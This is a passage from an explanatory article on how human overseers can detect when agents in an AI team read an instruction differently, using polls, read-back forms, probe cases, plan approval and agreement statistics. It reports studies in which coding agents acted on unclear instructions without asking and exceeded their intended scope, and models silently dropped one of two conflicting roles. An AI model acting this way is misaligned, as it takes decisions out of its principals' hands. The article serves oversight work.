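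Yang, Hu and colleagues give the example of a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], one program returns [1, 3, 5] because it drops every number that occurs more than once. Another keeps the first copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Both programs fit the request, and they would return the same result for a list with no repeated numbers.

On one set of tasks, 14% of pairs of GPT-4 programs behaved differently when the requirement was clear, and 28% did when it was ambiguous. On another set, which paired programs by different models, the figures were 51% and 57%. Programs by different models often differ even when the requirement is clear, partly because some are wrong, so an overseer needs a clear instruction for comparison here too.

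#### Why repeated runs can all agree

Using only one model avoids some of that noise but creates a more serious problem. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) sampled many programs from three models for versions of standard tasks whose requirements were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On one benchmark, all ten programs from a model behaved identically in 50–73% of the tasks. In those tasks, the model had settled on one reading, which was often not the intended one.

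Repeated runs can miss a reading partly by chance. If a model would choose a second reading in 20% of runs, the probability that ten runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A 95% chance of catching a reading that appears in only 1% of runs requires about 300 runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for 378 small programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they consider prohibitive at large scale. At the same rate, testing one important instruction would cost about a dollar. More runs won't reveal a reading that the model never produces, which is another reason to add a different model or a person.

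#### Building the contrast on purpose

In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) avoids relying on chance by first naming a point the request leaves open. A model then writes two programs that should differ only on that point and looks for an input that gives different results. A person sees both results and chooses one. For example, a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere might not specify how to handle a negative radius. Given a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not help the person choose, because both programs should return the same volume.

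Mitsui tested two models on 40 small programming tasks, each with one point known to be open to two readings. The models found an input that distinguished the two readings in 37 tasks, although a few of those inputs later proved unusable or exposed an unrelated bug. Ordinary test suites were much less reliable. Models wrote 600 from the same requirements, and 42.7% of them contained no test that could tell the readings apart.

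The equivalent for an office instruction is a *probe case*, a concrete case that every reader has to decide. One example is "A customer reported a broken login, received a possible fix and has not written for ten days. Is the ticket cleared?" A and B would answer this differently. If the customer had confirmed the fix, they would give the same answer, and the case would not reveal that they read the instruction differently.

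#### Gaps and forks in 5G

In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared working systems instead of sample programs. Their tool, SpecLens, guides a model through the rules for 5G mobile networks and looks for situations the text does not settle. They distinguish a gap, where no rule covers the situation, from a fork, where a rule allows several outcomes. For agent instructions, "fork" usually covers both. A gap needs a new rule, while a fork needs tighter wording. The instruction in the support example has a gap because it doesn't cover customers who stop replying, and a fork because "cleared" can be read in more than one way.

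Experts or a review of the code supported 185 of 197 findings from one model. Across three models, 60 findings led to real differences between two independent 5G systems. In one case, a network asks a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions, but one of the listed sessions no longer exists. One system skips the missing session and ends the rest, while the other system rejects the request and disconnects the phone.

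Of the 145 findings that two experts both accepted, 95 concerned the effect of a message, such as the state the system should end up in. This suggests that a useful first test of any instruction is to ask what should be true when the work is finished.

Without guidance from SpecLens, two frontier models produced 530 findings from the same specifications, but only 244 were real problems. In another 185, the models mistook freedom that the text deliberately allows for a defect. Only 5–17% of the gaps were found by all three models that SpecLens used. Using several models therefore catches more gaps, but someone who knows the purpose of the text has to remove the false alarms.

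### Polling, rewriting and polling again

These methods can be combined into a procedure for testing an instruction. None of the studies tested the whole procedure on a team of agents, so its details are a reasonable extrapolation from work on people, published rules and small programs.

1. **Choose the readers.** Use at least five who will not do the work, with models from two or more companies and, if possible, a person who knows the project. Give them the background the agents will have.
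2. **Ask for answers that depend on the reading.** Ask each reader for two or three numbers with the calculations, and a decision on several probe cases. Put a clear instruction through the same poll for comparison.
3. **Find the word or omission behind each large difference.** Set aside arithmetic mistakes and different factual assumptions.
4. **Ask the principal to choose.** Show a concrete case and its possible outcomes, such as the silent ticket closed or left open.
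5. **Change as little as possible.** Add a rule where the instruction says nothing, and tighten the wording where it allows too much.
6. **Poll fresh readers.** Repeat the old cases and add some new ones. Stop when the remaining differences would do no harm.

The support instruction might become: "By 5 p.m. on Friday, solve as many open tickets as you can. Close a ticket only after the customer confirms the solution. Leave the others open and report their number separately." On the second poll, every reader should say they would close none of the 90 silent tickets. If any reader still expects to close some of them, the wording needs more work.

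*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this kind of loop. Its system, SpecFix, samples 20 programs from a requirement, groups them by behaviour, makes a small change to the text to favour one group, and samples again. SpecFix changed about 24% of the requirements, and for those the share of correct programs was about a third higher than with the original wording. The changed text also improved other models' results, by 9.6% on average. When the researchers simply asked a model to find and fix ambiguity, results got slightly worse in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

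SpecFix uses the examples in the requirement to choose a meaning, or picks the most common reading if the examples don't settle it. Most workplace instructions have no such examples, so a system like this would often keep the agents' most common reading instead of the one the principal intended.

Repeating the old cases after every rewrite is important because a new rule can change the effect of an existing one. One of Mitsui's rules required a function to accept fractional numbers, so an input of 3.5 gave 29.75. When the prompt contained eleven more rules, including one to reject invalid input, both models treated 3.5 as invalid. Neither model identified this conflict in five attempts when asked to compare the rules, but running the old case exposed it immediately. In the support team, a new limit of one message per customer could stop an agent from asking for the confirmation it needs to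 close a ticket.

Even careful readers will miss some open points. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), agents that checked software from its specification before seeing the code raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. They often asked exactly what case-insensitivity meant, which the researchers had deliberately left open, but they never asked about the role of an administrator.

### When detail costs more than it saves

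Extra detail takes time to write and, as the ComplexIF results suggest, makes an agent more likely to miss a requirement. Jia and colleagues also tried a method that has a model ask clarifying questions and adds the answers to the requirements. With GPT-4o on one benchmark, the requirements it changed became nearly seven times as long on average, yet the overall share of correct programs fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. Many of the questions were about things the model would have got right anyway.

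A rough calculation can help an overseer decide whether to settle a fork:

expected saving = (fall in the chance of a clash) × (cost of a clash) × (number of uses)

Suppose defining "cleared" would reduce the chance of a clash from 40% to 10%, and each clash takes five hours to repair. The definition would save an average of 1.5 hours per use, so even one use would justify an hour of polling and a question to the head of support. Defining a phrase such as "by Friday", whose different readings do no harm, would save no time.

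An estimate of the harm from a clash should include damage that nobody can undo, such as messages already sent to customers. Gause and Weinberg cite the engineer Barry Boehm's analysis of 63 software projects, in which correcting a mistaken requirement after release cost 40 to 1,000 times as much as correcting it at the start. Those figures are more than 40 years old, and the difference may be smaller for software now that agents can rewrite code cheaply, but changing a sentence is still much easier than winning back 90 annoyed customers.

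Leaving some choices open is also useful, because a principal may want agents to use their judgement in situations nobody can predict. A rule for every case would prevent that. Tests can also remove this freedom by accident. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, some agents wrote tests that required unusual passwords to be handled in a particular way, although the specification left this open, and the tests blocked correct programs. If the head of support doesn't mind how agents word their replies, the instruction can leave the wording to them.

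## Asking each agent for its reading before it acts

An ambiguity poll shows where an instruction can be read in more than one way, but the people and models polled aren't the ones who will carry it out. Agents A and B each have their own role and context, which can lead them to a reading that no fresh reader would choose. The overseer therefore also needs a read-back from each agent, a statement of how it understands the instruction, before it acts.

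### What agents leave unsaid

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models a prompt that assigned two opposing roles at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. One of the eight pairs was a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Each model then received either an ordinary task or a direct question about whether the roles were compatible.

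| | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| States that the roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions a tension only | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, the models raised a conflict in 96% of their answers, but half of the task answers gave the user no sign of one. The models usually resolved it anyway. In 45% of the task answers, they followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, although about a third of those still leaned to one side. The head of support's instruction similarly demands both speed and the customers' goodwill, and an agent can resolve that conflict without leaving any trace in the finished work.

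The gap between 96% and 50% probably overstates what the models noticed by themselves. Lee and colleagues never asked the compatibility question about two roles that fit together, so the study doesn't show how often these models would have reported a tension that wasn't there. GPT-4o often raised such false alarms in the ConInstruct test when prompted to look for conflicts.

### Whether agents ask on their own

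Agents don't reliably ask about unclear instructions, so an overseer can't simply wait for their questions. The most direct evidence comes from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. Each task had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and identified the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Depending on the model and harness, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they touched the wrong object or went beyond the intended scope 56–68% of the time.

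Agents asked more questions when the target was unclear, but not consistently more when the action was unclear. Claude Code running Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the instruction stated the action most clearly, in 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and in 50% when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that several possible targets give an agent something concrete to ask about, such as which branch to delete, while a vague aim does not. "Clear the support backlog" identifies its target fairly well but leaves the aim vague, so an agent might ask which queue the head of support meant and never ask what "cleared" means. Higher stakes didn't lead to more caution either. Agents acted in about 65% of runs whether a mistake would be contained or far-reaching.

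The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The researchers think the difference may depend on whether the harness offers a specific tool for asking the user. An overseer should check that every agent on the team has such a tool, because an agent that didn't ask may have had no good way to do so. The models in this study are smaller than the current best ones.

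*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) scored eleven coding agents on 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks. The system prompt told every agent to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, yet the agents raised only 54–66% of the missing requirements in their first replies. Because of that prompt, the results don't show whether agents ask without being told to. In one task, where the researchers had changed "sort" to "organize", GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which direction, while CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking. Li and colleagues call vague terms the hardest of the three kinds of ambiguity. GPT-4o did worst on them when it wrote code without asking anything, but the agents' questioning scores were nearly the same for all three kinds.

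Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of a question as the difference it makes to the result:

value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result without asking

Suppose B would do what the head of support wanted in 40% of runs if it acted without asking, and in 90% if it first asked what "cleared" means. Asking would raise its success rate by 50 percentage points. The gain also depends on whether the agent can use the answer. In one travel task, a simulated user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane", and the untrained model copied the phrase into a malformed search instead of choosing flights with a single airline.

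CLEAT trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, together with a controller that predicts this value and decides when to insert a question. On a test of whether the agent asks about vague instructions and proceeds with clear ones, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.0%. But on another test, the trained system resolved every missing point in only 35% of tasks. The users were simulated, and the controller triggered many of the questions, so the improvement doesn't show that an ordinary agent would ask unprompted.

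Stronger models also fail to ask necessary questions. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) told agents they could message a simulated user while working with everyday apps such as email and shopping. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50% of the tasks with underspecified goals. In failed tasks across the whole benchmark, agents asked only 37–40% of the questions they needed to. When GPT-5.5 received all the answers in advance, its success rate rose from about 42% to 78%. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which tested models on real programming problems, similarly found that they struggled to tell underspecified instructions from complete ones, but improved by up to 74% when they asked questions.

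An agent that asks no questions may have understood the principal correctly, or it may have picked one of several possible readings without noticing the others. The overseer can only find out which by asking the agent.

### Setting up the question

Each agent should answer in the setting where it will work, with the same model, harness, standing instructions and tools. It should also look at the material first, with permission to read but not to change anything, because many ambiguities become apparent only once the agent has seen the material. In one AppWorld-UL example, a user asks an agent to return "the shirt I bought last week", and the agent finds several shirts in the order history. An agent that has not opened the ticket system doesn't know that 90 customers have stopped replying, so it has no reason to decide what to do about them.

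The overseer should question the agents separately and collect every answer before any agent can see another's, because agents may imitate each other, as Gao and Xiao's agents did. Until then, the answers should stay out of shared folders and task lists.

The question should also avoid naming the possible answers. Agent C counts a ticket as cleared after the first reply. If asked "Does 'cleared' mean closed or confirmed by the customer?", C would probably pick one of those two meanings instead of reporting its own. "When will you count a ticket as cleared?" allows any of the three answers.

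### Seven ways to ask

| Form | Request to the agent | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free restatement | "Explain in your own words what this instruction requires." | What the agent considers important | Forks hidden behind new vague words |
| Read-back with fixed fields | "Fill in this form." | Choices that a restatement skips | Topics the form leaves out |
| Probe cases | "What will you do with this ticket?" | The decision at a particular fork | Forks the overseer hasn't thought of |
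| Ranking | "Put these actions in order of preference." | Priorities and second choices | Actions missing from the list |
| Acceptance test | "Write the check that will show the work is finished." | The exact measure and stopping point | Limits that are hard to check, such as "without upsetting customers" |
| Clarifying questions | "What would you ask before starting?" | Gaps the agent has noticed | Choices it made without noticing |
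| Plan for approval | "List your steps and wait." | The order of work and likely side effects | What the agent counts as success |

No study has compared all seven forms on the same team, so the table is based partly on experiments with a single form and partly on reasoning from the running example.

The overseer should first ask the agent to restate the instruction in its own words, because this gives the agent the fewest hints. The overseer learns little from a vague paraphrase, but if the agent mentions customers' confirmation unprompted, that is good evidence that its reading includes it. The overseer can then ask more specific questions, and should keep the first answer to see whether the agent's answer changes.

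Clarifying questions are most useful alongside another way of asking for an agent's reading, because an agent asks only about points it already sees as unresolved. Chen and colleagues also observed agents that asked several questions at once and then matched the answers to the wrong questions. A principal who replies to a list of questions should repeat each one next to its answer.

### A read-back form

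A read-back with fixed fields makes every agent address the same points. A and B might fill in a form for the support backlog like this:

| Field | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| What will be true when you stop? | No ticket is open. | Every customer has confirmed a solution. |
| Which tickets may you change? | Open tickets, starting with the 90 silent ones. | Any ticket without a confirmed solution, including closed ones. |
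| What number will you report, and how will you count it? | Tickets closed since I started. | Tickets with a confirmation from the customer. |
| What will you avoid? | Repeated messages to people who have stopped writing. | Closing a problem that may still exist. |
| If you run out of time, what will you give up? | Waiting for confirmation. | The Friday deadline. |
| What will you do first, and can anyone undo it? | Close the 90 silent tickets. Anyone can reopen them. | Message the 90 customers. Nobody can recall a message. |
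| What did you decide that the instruction doesn't settle? | A ticket is cleared when it is closed. | A ticket is cleared when the customer confirms. |
| What led you to that choice? | My standing instructions track ticket volume. | My role is to represent the customer. |
| What have you not decided? | What to do if a customer writes back after closure. | How long to wait for a reply. |

The fields cover the parts of a reading (scope, measure, limits, priority and stopping point), and four more help the overseer act on the answers. The overseer asks about the first action to learn how soon a conflict must be resolved. If A will close the silent tickets within minutes, the overseer has to settle the meaning of "cleared" before letting A start.

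An agent can give a plausible reason for its choice that had little to do with how it made that choice. The overseer should therefore treat the explanation only as a clue and check the agent's standing instructions for a line that could have led to the choice. If there is one, changing it may also solve the problem for later tasks.

The last field lets the agent leave something open. Without it, an agent that has no view on how long to wait for a customer may make up a number to complete the form. The overseer can add fields for a particular job, but each one prompts the agent to consider a topic it might otherwise have ignored.

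### Probe cases and the battalion study

Armies have long faced a version of this problem, because a commander's orders have to guide subordinates when events depart from the plan. Shattuck (2000), in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested how well orders did this in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare a counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

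An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander described the response he expected from each company commander, and the company commanders described how they would respond. The 16 company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes.

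The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of the 32 episodes (53%). Three of those matches were coincidences, in which a company commander had misunderstood the available information but happened to choose the expected action. In three more, the two responses were substantially different, but the battalion commander counted them as a match because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 episodes (34%).

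The mismatches appeared even though every company commander had briefed a plan back to his superior. Superiors evidently had not learned from these briefings how their subordinates would respond when the plan stopped working. How long the officers had worked together, from one week to 21 months, made no clear difference. Some pairs also disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay", which company commanders would have had little reason to ask about.

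Only four battalions took part, and the episodes within a battalion were not independent, so the percentages are rough. There was also no comparison group that skipped the briefing, so the study can't show how much the briefing helped. Still, it gives an overseer two good models for probe cases:

- **A blocked plan.** "It is Thursday afternoon, and the system can't send any more messages until Monday. Sixty customers have not confirmed. What will you do?"
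- **Early success.** "By Wednesday evening there are no open tickets. What will you do next?"

A would probably close the 60 tickets in the first case and stop work in the second. B would leave the 60 open in the first case and start searching closed tickets for problems nobody had confirmed as solved in the second. The overseer should ask for the reason as well as the action. Otherwise, actions that match by coincidence could look like a shared reading, as they did in three of Shattuck's episodes.

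It also helps if the principal writes down their own answers before reading the agents'. Shattuck asked the battalion commanders for their expectations first, but some still accepted responses that differed from their own. A principal with no written answers to compare against could be even more lenient.

### Ranking possible actions

A probe case usually produces one action, while a ranking also shows what an agent would do if its first choice were unavailable. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had leaders and subordinates rank possible courses of action in a simulated law-enforcement task. They measured shared interpretation by how closely the leaders' rankings correlated with the subordinates'.

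The usual formula for a rank correlation is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of actions and d is the difference between the two ranks given to an action. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite ones give −1. Suppose A and B rank five ways to handle a silent ticket:

| Action | A's rank | B's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close it now | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Send a last message and close it in two days | 2 | 4 | 4 |
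| Leave it open and report it separately | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Send a reminder and leave it open | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Ask a technician to test the repair again | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9, which is close to complete opposition. Two agents with a high correlation can still choose different first actions. If their rankings were identical except that the top two actions were swapped, ρ would be 0.9. The overseer should therefore check the first choices as well as the correlation.

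Winner and colleagues also found that when a mission changed unexpectedly, leaders and subordinates agreed more if the statement of intent gave the values for setting priorities than if it prescribed particular actions. For the support team, "a customer's confirmation matters more than the deadline" might therefore help in more unexpected situations than "send a reminder after ten days". The experiment tested people, and agents may respond differently.

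Rankings have a weakness because someone has to supply the list, and an agent that had never thought of asking a technician will consider it once it is listed. Berggren, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The shared priorities measure as a way of assessing team strategic awareness*, tested a measure based on items that the participants generated themselves. An overseer could adapt this by having each agent list possible actions, combining the lists in random order, and asking every agent to rank the result. The combined list would still spread one agent's ideas to the others, so the ranking should come after the restatement and the form.

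### Tests written by the agent

An acceptance test forces an agent to turn "cleared" into something a program can check. A might write a test that passes when a ticket's status is "closed", B one that looks for the customer's confirmation, and C one that looks for a first reply. The overseer can then run all three on a few made-up tickets:

| Made-up ticket | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
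| Open, no reply yet | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Open, first reply sent | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Closed after a reply, customer silent | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Closed after a reply, customer confirmed | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the middle two rows separate the readings, and they separate all three. It is safer for the overseer to choose the sample tickets than to rely on examples the agents include, because Mitsui found that tests written by models often fail to separate two readings.

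Tests are much better at describing a finished state than a limit. An agent could count the messages each customer receives, but that wouldn't show whether the messages upset anyone. If an agent writes no test for a limit, the overseer shouldn't conclude that the agent intends to ignore the limit.

### Plans submitted for approval

Many agent products already make an agent pause before it changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude can't edit files until an engineer accepts its plan. Anthropic describes a workflow that logs the plan, its revisions and the approver's name, and sends higher-risk changes to a technical lead or architect. Anthropic also recommends tracking how often the finished change matches the plan.

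Google's programming agent has a similar mode, described in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026). The agent can read and search the project but cannot modify its files. It asks about the user's goals and then proposes a strategy for review. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes a read-only setting for users who want to discuss or plan work without making changes.

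Plan approval also works inside teams. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes how a user can require a Claude Code teammate to stay in read-only mode until the lead agent approves its plan. A third-party summary, skills.sh's *claude code agent teams*, adds that the lead approves or rejects plans by itself, and that the user can influence its decisions by putting criteria in the prompt. Anthropic labels agent teams experimental and turns them off by default.

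A lead agent's approval offers limited protection against a misreading, because the lead may have misread the instruction too. If it takes "cleared" to mean closed, it will approve A's plan and perhaps reject B's, and the head of support may never learn that there were two readings. The head of support could instead tell the lead to "reject any plan that doesn't state when a ticket counts as cleared, and send me those statements before approving anything", and then compare the readings directly.

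Human approval also has limits. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. These prompts cover single actions, and people may read a full plan more carefully. But a plan can look sensible without showing how the agent read the instruction. B and C could both submit "review all open tickets, reply to each customer, report the total on Friday", even though C will stop after the replies and B will wait for confirmations.

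*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes the steps an agent intends to take from the facts that must hold when it finishes. A step can run without error and still miss the intended result or damage neighbouring records. The paper recommends that users specify what must change and what must stay the same. An overseer can attach the read-back form to the plan and approve both together. In CooperBench, early plans were associated with fewer overlapping edits, but agreement about where to edit didn't produce more working programs.

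### The cost in time and tokens

The answers themselves take little time or computation to produce. In the Silent Arbitration experiments, the median request took 4.8 seconds. By the researchers' rough count, an average answer was about 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or somewhat under 400 words. Three such read-backs would total about 1,500 tokens. If the agents answered at the same time, an overseer might wait only a few seconds, or longer with models that reason at length first.

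When an overseer asks an agent for its reading, the context usually costs more than the answer, because the model has to process everything the agent has already read. If three agents each have a context of 50,000 tokens, and the overseer asks for a restatement, a form and a set of probe cases in separate rounds, the models will process about 450,000 tokens of input. Providers often charge less for text they have processed recently, so the added cost may be much smaller than the full price of those tokens.

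The main drawback is likely to be the demand on people's time. The ClarEval agents needed an average of 1.5 to 2.4 turns to resolve a missing requirement, and the quickest one tended to combine its questions in a single message. If the head of support checks messages twice a day, one extra turn could add half a day's delay. An overseer can collect the questions from all the agents, remove the duplicates and send one list.

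When an agent has a limited number of turns, asking questions can also use up turns it needs for the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried training their model to favour questions that reveal as much as possible about the user, rather than those that most improve the result. Compared with training that had no such guidance, success fell by 3.3 percentage points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecom tasks. The researchers suggest that the questions may have left fewer turns for the task.

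The full set of questions is therefore best saved for work that is hard to undo or affects things the agents share. In the maintenance tasks, agents exceeded their scope in 60–77% of runs on shared controls, such as traffic routing and server capacity, compared with 14–38% on other kinds of work. A one-line restatement may be enough for three agents drafting separate replies.

### When the question creates the reading

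A question can change the reading it is meant to reveal. An agent that has never considered closing silent tickets may start considering it after seeing "close it now" in a list of actions. A form that asks what the agent will give up first may lead it to invent a priority. Once an agent has written that "cleared" means closed, the statement stays in its context and will probably influence its later steps, even if it would have chosen another reading without the question.

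The structure of a prompt seems to matter more than its exact wording. Lee and colleagues assigned the same two roles in three ways: as one combined role, as two separate roles, and as a list of traits without role names. On average, about 28% of the answers would have had to change category (from compromise to taking one side, for example) for the results of two versions to match. For simple paraphrases, the figure was about 3%. Lee and colleagues varied the instruction rather than a question about it, but their result is a good reason to give every agent the same form with the fields in the same order. If A received a form and B an open-ended question, the overseer couldn't tell how much of the difference between their answers came from the agents.

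An overseer can measure how often the questions themselves prompt agents to report a tension by asking the same questions about a clear instruction. Silent Arbitration lacked this kind of comparison. Suppose 9 out of 10 runs report a tension in "clear the backlog without upsetting customers", and 6 out of 10 report one in "add the label 'billing' to every ticket about an invoice". Most of the tension reported in the first instruction would then come from the question.

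An overseer can also copy the agent's session and question the copy, so that the question doesn't influence the original's work. The original may still choose a different reading by chance, so the overseer would need to question several copies to see how often they agree. If the overseer questions the working agent instead, its answer stays in its context and may help it keep to one reading. None of these studies compared the two approaches on a team of agents. Copies are better suited to testing an instruction that many agents will use. Questioning the working agent is better just before a risky job, though the agent may not act on the reading it gives.

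## Comparing the readings and flagging conflicts

Once the agents have given their read-backs, the overseer has several statements of one instruction and needs a list of the points where they conflict. *ExComm* (2026) offers a useful format. It presents a system that compares the factual beliefs of agents working on the same problem in parallel, and writes a report naming the agents in each conflict, the subject and each agent's claim. For the support backlog, an entry could look like this:

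- **Agents:** A and B
- **Subject:** tickets whose customers have stopped replying
- **A's claim:** closing the ticket clears it
- **B's claim:** only the customer's confirmation clears it
- **Deciding case:** a ticket that A closed after a reply, followed by ten days of silence

The deciding case is an addition to ExComm's format. It lets the principal settle the point without reading both forms.

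ExComm's data also suggest how often a comparison misses errors. When four parallel agents worked on mathematics and research questions, 67.0–71.5% of their errors contradicted another agent's belief. For 19.4–22.9% of the errors, no other agent had a view on the matter, and for 5.6–13.6%, other agents held the same false belief. These were errors of fact, so the proportions may differ for readings, but a comparison can still miss misreadings in the same two ways. If C's form doesn't mention silent customers, the overseer should ask C about them and not assume that C agrees. A misreading that the agents share won't appear on the list.

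### Why similar wording is a poor guide

The quickest way to compare read-backs is to have a program score how similar they are. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the encoder treats the texts as alike. Another common tool is an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested such tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers:

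| Pair of answers | Same meaning? | Tool | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General encoder | 0.91 |
| Contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" | No | A language model's internal representations | 0.87 |
| A short and a long version of the same answer | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 |
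| A full sentence and the bare name | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 |

The scores come from different tools and aren't strictly comparable, but each tool fails badly on its own test. A general encoder would probably rate "A ticket is cleared when we close it" and "A ticket is cleared when the customer confirms it" as nearly identical because they share most of their words. An entailment model could make the opposite mistake and treat two answers with the same reading as different, for example if B writes "customer confirmation" and a fourth agent writes two full sentences.

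Hoche and colleagues used an encoder that reads the question along with each answer and learns to pick out the fact that matters. Results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons when it replaced the usual tools. Their answers were mostly short facts, which are easier to compare than readings of an instruction. Still, an overseer can borrow the idea by comparing read-backs one question at a time. Two answers to "When will you count a ticket as cleared?" are easier to match than two whole forms, and a read-back with fixed fields already divides the text this way.

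### Grouping answers by meaning

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for grouping answers, which puts two answers in one group only if each implies the other. A one-way test would merge B's and C's readings and hide the conflict. Every ticket that B counts as cleared is also cleared for C, because a customer can hardly confirm a solution before anyone has replied, but C also counts many tickets that B does not.

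A language model can apply this test to the answers in each field. The overseer should ask it directly, in a separate step, whether the answers conflict, since Lee and colleagues found that models often don't mention a conflict while doing an ordinary task. But He and colleagues found that models told to look for conflicts also raise false alarms. To guard against these, the overseer can require the comparing model to name a ticket that the two agents would treat differently. If it can't find one, the answers may differ only in wording.

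*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that merging distinct meanings in one group makes disagreement look too small, while splitting paraphrases across groups makes it look too large. Its method rejects a grouping if even one group is too loose, because a good average can hide a bad group. It also picks a representative answer from each group, giving a person something short to check.

### Entropy over the groups

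The entropy formula that He, Nadeem and colleagues used for verdicts on a rule also works for readings if each group of matching answers counts as one verdict. If A, B and C each read the instruction differently, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If two agents agree and the third differs, it is −(2/3 log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 log₂ 1/3), or 0.92 bits.

The overseer can calculate this for each field of the form and start with the field that has the highest value. In the support example, the agents give three different answers about when a ticket is cleared (1.58 bits). When asked what to give up if time runs short, A and C put the Friday deadline first, and B puts the customer first (0.92 bits).

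With only a few answers, entropy tends to come out too low because it leaves out readings that haven't appeared yet. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If n answers fall into k groups, and f₁ of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of readings is:

kn / (n − f₁)

Suppose the overseer questions ten copies of A. Seven answer "closed", two answer "confirmed" and one answers "first reply". The estimated number of readings is 3 × 10 / (10 − 1), or about 3.3, so the ten answers probably include most of the readings A would give. If the overseer questions only three copies and they split two to one, the estimate is 2 × 3 / (3 − 1) = 3, which suggests that one reading is still missing. If all three answers differ, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

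McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another to cover such cases. With ten answers per question, their adjusted entropy had a smaller error than the usual calculation, measured against a reference based on 100 answers, in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. A team of exactly three agents whose readings don't change between runs needs no correction, because the overseer has already questioned the whole team. The correction helps when an agent's reading does vary or when the overseer plans to add agents.

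Some systems flag any disagreement between readings. According to *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), an earlier system called ClarifyGPT labels a requirement ambiguous whenever its entropy is above zero. On a support team, this rule would flag a disagreement between "Thursday night" and "Friday evening" the same way as one between "closed" and "confirmed".

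An entropy of zero doesn't prove that an instruction is clear either. In an example from Richter and Papadakis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. It consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Models also settled on a single wrong reading in roughly 3%, 10% and 32% of the tasks in the original versions of three standard programming benchmarks, which researchers generally assume to be clear.

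### Agreement on probe cases

Probe cases avoid much of the difficulty of comparing language because each agent answers yes or no. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) groups programs by their results on the same inputs, much as differential testing does. It also measures how far apart the groups are, which entropy does not capture.

For the support team, the inputs could be ten made-up tickets. The overseer asks each agent whether each ticket is cleared:

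| Ticket | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed after a reply, customer confirmed | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed after a reply, customer silent | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open after a reply, customer silent | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Open, no reply yet | 3 | No | No | No |

Three tickets are unanimously cleared, and three are unanimously not cleared. Two get two votes for "cleared", and two get one.

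Fleiss' kappa extends the chance-corrected agreement score to three or more judges. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which used it for yes-or-no decisions by three judges, gives the formula:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

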